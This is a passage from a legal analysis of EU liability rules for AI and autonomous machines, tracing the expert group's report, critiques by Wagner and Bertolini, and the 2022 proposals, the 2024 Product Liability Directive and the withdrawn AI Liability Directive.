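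A better reply to Wagner is that the owner decides how much the car is used. Wendehorst contrasts an owner who commutes every day with one who goes shopping once a week. If the commuter drives 20,000 kilometres a year and the shopper 2,000, with an expected harm of 2 cents per kilometre, they cause expected harm of €400 and €40 a year. If the manufacturer pays for accidents and adds the average, €220 a year, to what each owner pays, the shopper subsidises the commuter, who has no reason to drive less. Wagner answers that the manufacturer can charge by intensity of use, much as motor insurers already do. A charge of 2 cents per kilometre would restore the incentive to drive less, as long as the manufacturer can record the distance. But a manufacturer that charges this way also fits the experts' description of a backend operator, whose pay may depend on how intensively people use the machine.

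Wagner's solution would not, however, give victims the single entry point that Bertolini and Episcopo want. Owners would remain liable for fault and under any strict liability that national law already imposes. German law, for example, still makes the keeper of a self-driving car strictly liable, as a 2021 statute confirmed.

Zech also puts manufacturers first, but would add strict liability for operators whose main business is running digital systems. He argues that strict liability makes people weigh the benefits of an activity against its risks, and that consumers know too little about the risks to do this. On his test, a company that runs a fleet of delivery robots for other firms could be strictly liable, but a retailer that uses a few robots to deliver its own goods probably could not. The line is clear enough for most firms, but it leaves the retailer under fault liability, which has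 little effect on how many trips it sends the robots on.

Bertolini and Episcopo want legislators to make one party liable for each class of application, and Bertolini's 2025 study for Parliament again favours a single responsible operator. In their 2021 article, they preferred the party that benefits from using or selling the technology and controls its risks. The experts defined an operator in nearly the same way, and they also wanted legislators to name the liable operator for each technology. Bertolini and Episcopo disagree with the experts mainly about what should happen until legislators do this, and about whether the victim should have to deal with anyone besides the liable operator.

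### Legal personality as a way to name one defendant

For some applications, Bertolini and Episcopo would leave open the option of making the machine itself the sole defendant. They compare this to the legal fiction behind a company and do not claim that a machine is a moral subject. A class of machines could have legal personality if each machine was registered, disclosed certain information, held a minimum amount of capital and perhaps carried insurance. The firms that built and ran a machine would own shares in it, receive part of its revenue and bear its losses in proportion. A victim would sue the machine without needing to know which firm had made the mistake.

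The experts' argument against making a car liable in its own name applies here too, because the machine's assets and insurance would in effect cap the damages. Wagner makes the same objection. If a machine has €50,000 of capital and €1 million of insurance, and causes €3 million of harm, the victims bear the remaining €1.95 million. He argues that a legislature that wants to limit liability can set a cap openly, without creating a new legal person.

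Bertolini and Episcopo could reply that a legislature can require enough insurance, and that the experts rejected legal personality too broadly. The experts were more cautious than their critics suggest. They saw "currently no need" for legal personality, addressed only liability, and took no view on company law. But company law also weakens the case for a new kind of legal person. Several firms that build and run a fleet can already set up an ordinary company, transfer the machines to it, divide the shares and insure it. A legislature could require them to do so and make that company the first defendant. Victims would then have a single entry point for claims, and courts could use existing rules on when a company's owners must answer for its debts.

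## The report's standing in law-making and scholarship

The experts had no power to make law, so the report's standing depends on how others used it. Officials may have relied on it when they drafted proposals, and scholars may have cited it or adopted its terms. But a statute can resemble one of the report's findings without having drawn on it, because both follow older law, and a term can spread after people have forgotten who coined it. Citations by the experts themselves are also weaker evidence of the report's standing.

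### Early reactions

Early readers disagreed about how much change the experts wanted. According to MLex's *Current EU liability rules ensure basic protection for harm* (2020), a summary from a regulatory news service, companies needed no new liability rules for AI, only slight amendments to existing ones. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*, a story from a Brussels news agency, broadly agreed and emphasised that the experts saw no need to make robots legal persons. Eurosmart's *Experts' report on AI*, a notice from an association of digital security companies, instead led with the need for new liability rules. The experts had found that national law already gave victims basic protection, but strict liability for delivery robots and a reversed burden of proof would be more than slight amendments in many member states.

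On 9 January 2020, Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, explained the report to Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. According to Eurosmart, he stressed that the report was not the Commission's official position and that the Commission did not yet have one. Eurosmart's account also describes high-risk applications as fully autonomous systems that expose the public to a risk to life or another important interest. The report's Finding 9 does not require full autonomy, so a stricter version of the experts' test was circulating within two months of publication.

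The European Commission nevertheless drew on the report six weeks later. Its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which accompanied the White Paper on AI, credits the experts on three points: easing the victim's burden of proof when someone breaks a safety rule, the special risks of autonomous machines in public places, and defendants who fail to record data or refuse to share them. At this stage, the Commission did not commit itself to any of the experts' solutions, but the experts had helped to decide which questions it asked. It asked the public whether the EU should ease the burden of proof and whether some applications needed strict liability with compulsory insurance. Its examples of such applications went beyond heavy moving objects to services with similar risks, such as traffic management and power distribution.

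### The two proposals of September 2022

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) for the second proposal gives an example that helps to compare both proposals with the experts' findings. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, and one of them fails to recognise a colourful stroller in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner and injures the baby inside. The robot's vision software may have made an error, its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The company's remote supervisor may not have been paying attention, or someone may have attacked the sensors.

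If the law made operators of such robots strictly liable, as the experts suggested, the family would have to prove little more than that the robot hit the stroller. The Commission instead offered them a product liability claim against the manufacturer and help proving a fault claim against the cleaning company.

The product liability proposal came close to the experts' ideas. Wagner explains that it covered all software, as well as digital services that the manufacturer integrated into the product or controlled, if the product needed them to perform one of its functions. This would often have settled whether a map company must pay when an outdated map sends a self-driving car into roadworks. If the car's manufacturer had integrated the map service, both firms could be liable for a defective map, whether or not either was an "operator". The injured worker would still have to establish that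 the map was defective.

The proposal also made manufacturers liable for defects they introduced through later updates. Wagner thinks courts should judge an update's safety by the standards at the time of its release, but still judge unchanged hardware by the standards at the time the product first went on sale. Otherwise, a small software update could expose a manufacturer to claims that ten-year-old brakes did not meet current expectations.

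The AI Liability Directive dealt mainly with evidence. If the family suspected that nobody had cleaned the robot's sensors, and the cleaning company withheld the data that would settle the matter, the court would presume that the sensors were dirty unless the company proved otherwise. The experts had proposed almost the same rule for withheld logs. Their rule also covered data that the defendant had never recorded, but the Commission's plan relied on the records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

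Under the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), if the family could show that the company had ignored the instructions for use, for instance by sending the robot onto uneven ground crowded with pedestrians, the court would presume that this had caused the accident. The experts also wanted a breach of safety rules to help the victim prove causation, but they would have reversed the burden of proving fault as well where proof was disproportionately difficult and costly. The Commission explained that it rejected a reversal of the burden of proof because higher liability risks for providers, operators and users might hamper innovation. If the company handed over all its data and the data revealed no breach, the family would still have to prove fault.

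The Commission also considered harmonising strict liability for AI uses "with a particular risk profile", together with compulsory insurance, but left this to a later review. In its public consultation, which had 233 respondents, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. DIGITALEUROPE's *New liability rules* (2022), a statement from an association of digital companies, objected even to the milder proposal, arguing that there was not enough evidence for separate AI rules and that the existing framework needed only minor changes.

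Wagner concluded that the Commission had "abandoned" Parliament's focus on operators entirely, and hoped that the idea would not be revived. He was right about the rules the Commission proposed, but the planned review kept open the possibility of strict liability for operators.

| Experts' proposal | Commission's proposals of 2022 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Treat software as a product | Adopted | Adopted |
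| Make producers liable for defects in later updates | Adopted | Adopted |
| Abolish the development risk defence | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presume facts against a defendant who withholds evidence | Adopted in both proposals | Adopted for product liability |
| Ease proof after a breach of safety rules | Adopted in both proposals | Adopted for product liability |
| Reverse the burden of proving fault where proof is too difficult | Rejected | Outside its scope |
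| Make operators of dangerous technology strictly liable | Left to a later review | Outside its scope |

### How much came from the experts

The Commission traces its preparatory work on the AI Liability Directive to the creation of the New Technologies Formation in 2018. It credits the report with assessing the challenges that AI poses to national liability rules, though it also relies on other material, including three later studies. In its work on product liability, the Commission likewise cited the experts on the shortcomings of the 1985 Directive. These references are good evidence that officials used the experts' analysis of the problems, but they do not establish that officials took particular rules from the report. The Commission attributes the request for strict liability to Parliament.

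The strongest case for a direct link between the report and later legislative proposals is the rule on breaches of safety law, which the European Commission credited to the experts in 2020 and proposed a version of two years later. The origins of the disclosure rules are more mixed. The Commission's impact assessment compares them with earlier directives on compensation for breaches of competition law and on the enforcement of intellectual property rights. Bertolini traces the new product liability rules on defects and causation to European case law. Lawyers were debating whether software was a product long before the experts met.

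The Commission's plans for the development risk defence bear a more distinctive resemblance to the report's commentary. That commentary, milder than the experts' finding, would have denied the defence only where unforeseen developments were predictable. While preparing the reform, the Commission considered keeping producers liable for undiscoverable defects in products designed with "limited predictability". It does not attribute the idea to the experts, and the 2024 Directive kept the defence.

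The Commission's impact assessment also relies heavily on a comparative study of tort law by Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch, both members of the New Technologies Formation, and the American scholar Mark Geistfeld. The Commission used the study to describe national liability rules and to explain why victims struggle to trace damage caused by AI to a human mistake. So the members' influence went further than references to the report suggest, though it is hard to separate from the report's own.

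The European Parliament's web page on the proposal, *AI liability directive*, names the Commission's 2020 report and Parliament's own resolution as the background. It does not mention that the experts contributed to both.

### The law in December 2026

The EU adopted the 2024 Directive in October of that year. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive still governs older ones. If the cleaning robot went on sale before that date, the family would have to rely on the old rules even if the accident happened years later.

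For newer robots, the family will be able to claim against the producer of defective software, ask for evidence and benefit from presumptions about the defect and its role in the accident. But Bertolini argues that the old law's main weakness remains because liability still depends on a defect. He also objects that terms such as "excessive difficulty" and "technical complexity" give judges wide discretion over when to help a victim. He and Episcopo had made much the same complaint about the experts' rules on evidence.

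The AI Liability Directive never became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament responsible for the file, wanted to continue, but Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. According to *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, an overview from the legal publisher Chambers, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 amid wider doubts about over-regulation. The withdrawal also ended the planned review of strict liability.

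Wagner argued in 2022 that the AI Liability Directive would add little in cases of physical injury, because the product liability proposal already offered similar help against the manufacturer. He thought it would be useful mainly where product liability did not apply, as with purely financial losses, violations of personality rights and damage to commercial property. On this view, the withdrawal matters more to a job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software than to the baby in the stroller.

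This is mostly persuasive, but the baby's family loses something too. If the robot was not defective and the accident happened because the remote supervisor was not paying attention, product liability would not help them. They would have to bring a claim against the cleaning company, and national law alone now determines how hard that claim is to prove. Some member states might make the company strictly liable, while others would require proof of fault.

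### Bertolini's return to strict liability

On 24 July 2025, while the Commission was still considering the withdrawal, Parliament published a study by Bertolini that its Legal Affairs Committee had requested. The study is the most direct recent attempt to revive the operator model, recommending that a single operator be strictly liable for high-risk AI systems. It gives Bertolini's own view, not Parliament's.

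Bertolini compared four options: withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, keeping it unchanged, rewriting it to include a uniform fault rule for high-risk systems, and turning it into a strict liability regime. He preferred strict liability and considered the uniform fault rule an acceptable second best. He thought keeping the proposal unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because courts would go back to familiar national rules and an existing EU directive would make it harder to pass a better one.

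Withdrawal also had a serious drawback. Bertolini expected member states to fill the gap with different rules, and pointed to Germany's law on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI. A company that ran the same robots in several countries would have to comply with several liability regimes, and people hurt by identical machines would have different rights. He therefore rejected the idea that passing fewer EU laws necessarily means less regulation. His warning is reasonable, but an EU regime would simplify matters only if it replaced national claims rather than adding another.

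Bertolini is now closer to the experts in some respects than he was in 2021, when he and Episcopo left open the possibility of making some machines legal persons. He now prefers strict liability and insurance, and thinks that existing and reasonably foreseeable technology does not require legal personality, which is nearly what the experts concluded. He still gives rules on evidence a smaller role than they did, because he expects a clear strict liability rule to make disclosure duties and presumptions largely unnecessary.

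Bertolini uses the report mainly to argue that the Commission ignored a consensus among its advisers. He writes that five of six expert studies for the EU institutions called for a separate strict liability regime, but his table lists only four that did, including his own earlier study for Parliament. The other two did not address the question. Four studies are still notable support, but they are weaker evidence of a consensus, especially since the Commission also had to consider businesses that opposed strict liability.

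His table also lists disclosure as a subject the experts did not cover, although their rules on logging and withheld data deal with it. He cites the report as authority for strict operator liability and for reforming product liability, but gives little attention to its detailed rules on evidence, which had more success with legislators.

### Members and outsiders

Much of the early commentary came from the experts themselves. Koch, Piotr Machnikowski and Wendehorst contributed to a 2020 special issue of the *Journal of European Tort Law*. Montagnani acknowledged that *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies*, an article she co-wrote, reflected her work in the group. The article's headings include the duty of care, vicarious liability, logging by design, and commercial or technological units, all subjects of the report's findings.

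Members of the group also took part in later work that might look independent. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that advises on European legislation, cited the report in its 2022 response to the Commission's consultation as evidence that the 1985 Directive needed modernising. Wagner lists Koch, Machnikowski and Wendehorst, who had all helped to write the report, among those who wrote the response. A 2023 book containing two studies for the Commission reprints the report in an annex and refers to it repeatedly. Karner, Koch and Wendehorst wrote for that book.

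The reprint makes the report easier to find and cite, and the members' articles help explain what the group meant, but both are weak evidence that other scholars accepted its conclusions. The members also did not always defend the report as it stood. Wendehorst suggested that a small change to product liability might work better than a new regime for operators, which is one of the more serious challenges to the report's central proposal.

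Critics outside the group have studied the report closely, above all Bertolini and Episcopo, who devoted a whole article to it. Its terms have become more widely known than the report itself. In a 2022 article, Wagner credits Parliament's draft with introducing the distinction between frontend and backend operators, although the draft took it from the experts. Bertolini likewise takes his definition of the operator from Parliament's draft. The overview from Chambers goes straight from Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots to the Commission's 2022 proposal, skipping the report.

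A future liability law may not keep even the term "operator". The AI Act assigns most of its duties to "providers", who develop AI systems or have them developed, and "deployers", who use them professionally. Bertolini suggests that a liability law could use these terms instead, so that firms would not have to work out their position under two sets of definitions. Legislators would still have to decide whether the provider or the deployer should pay when both have some control over the machine.
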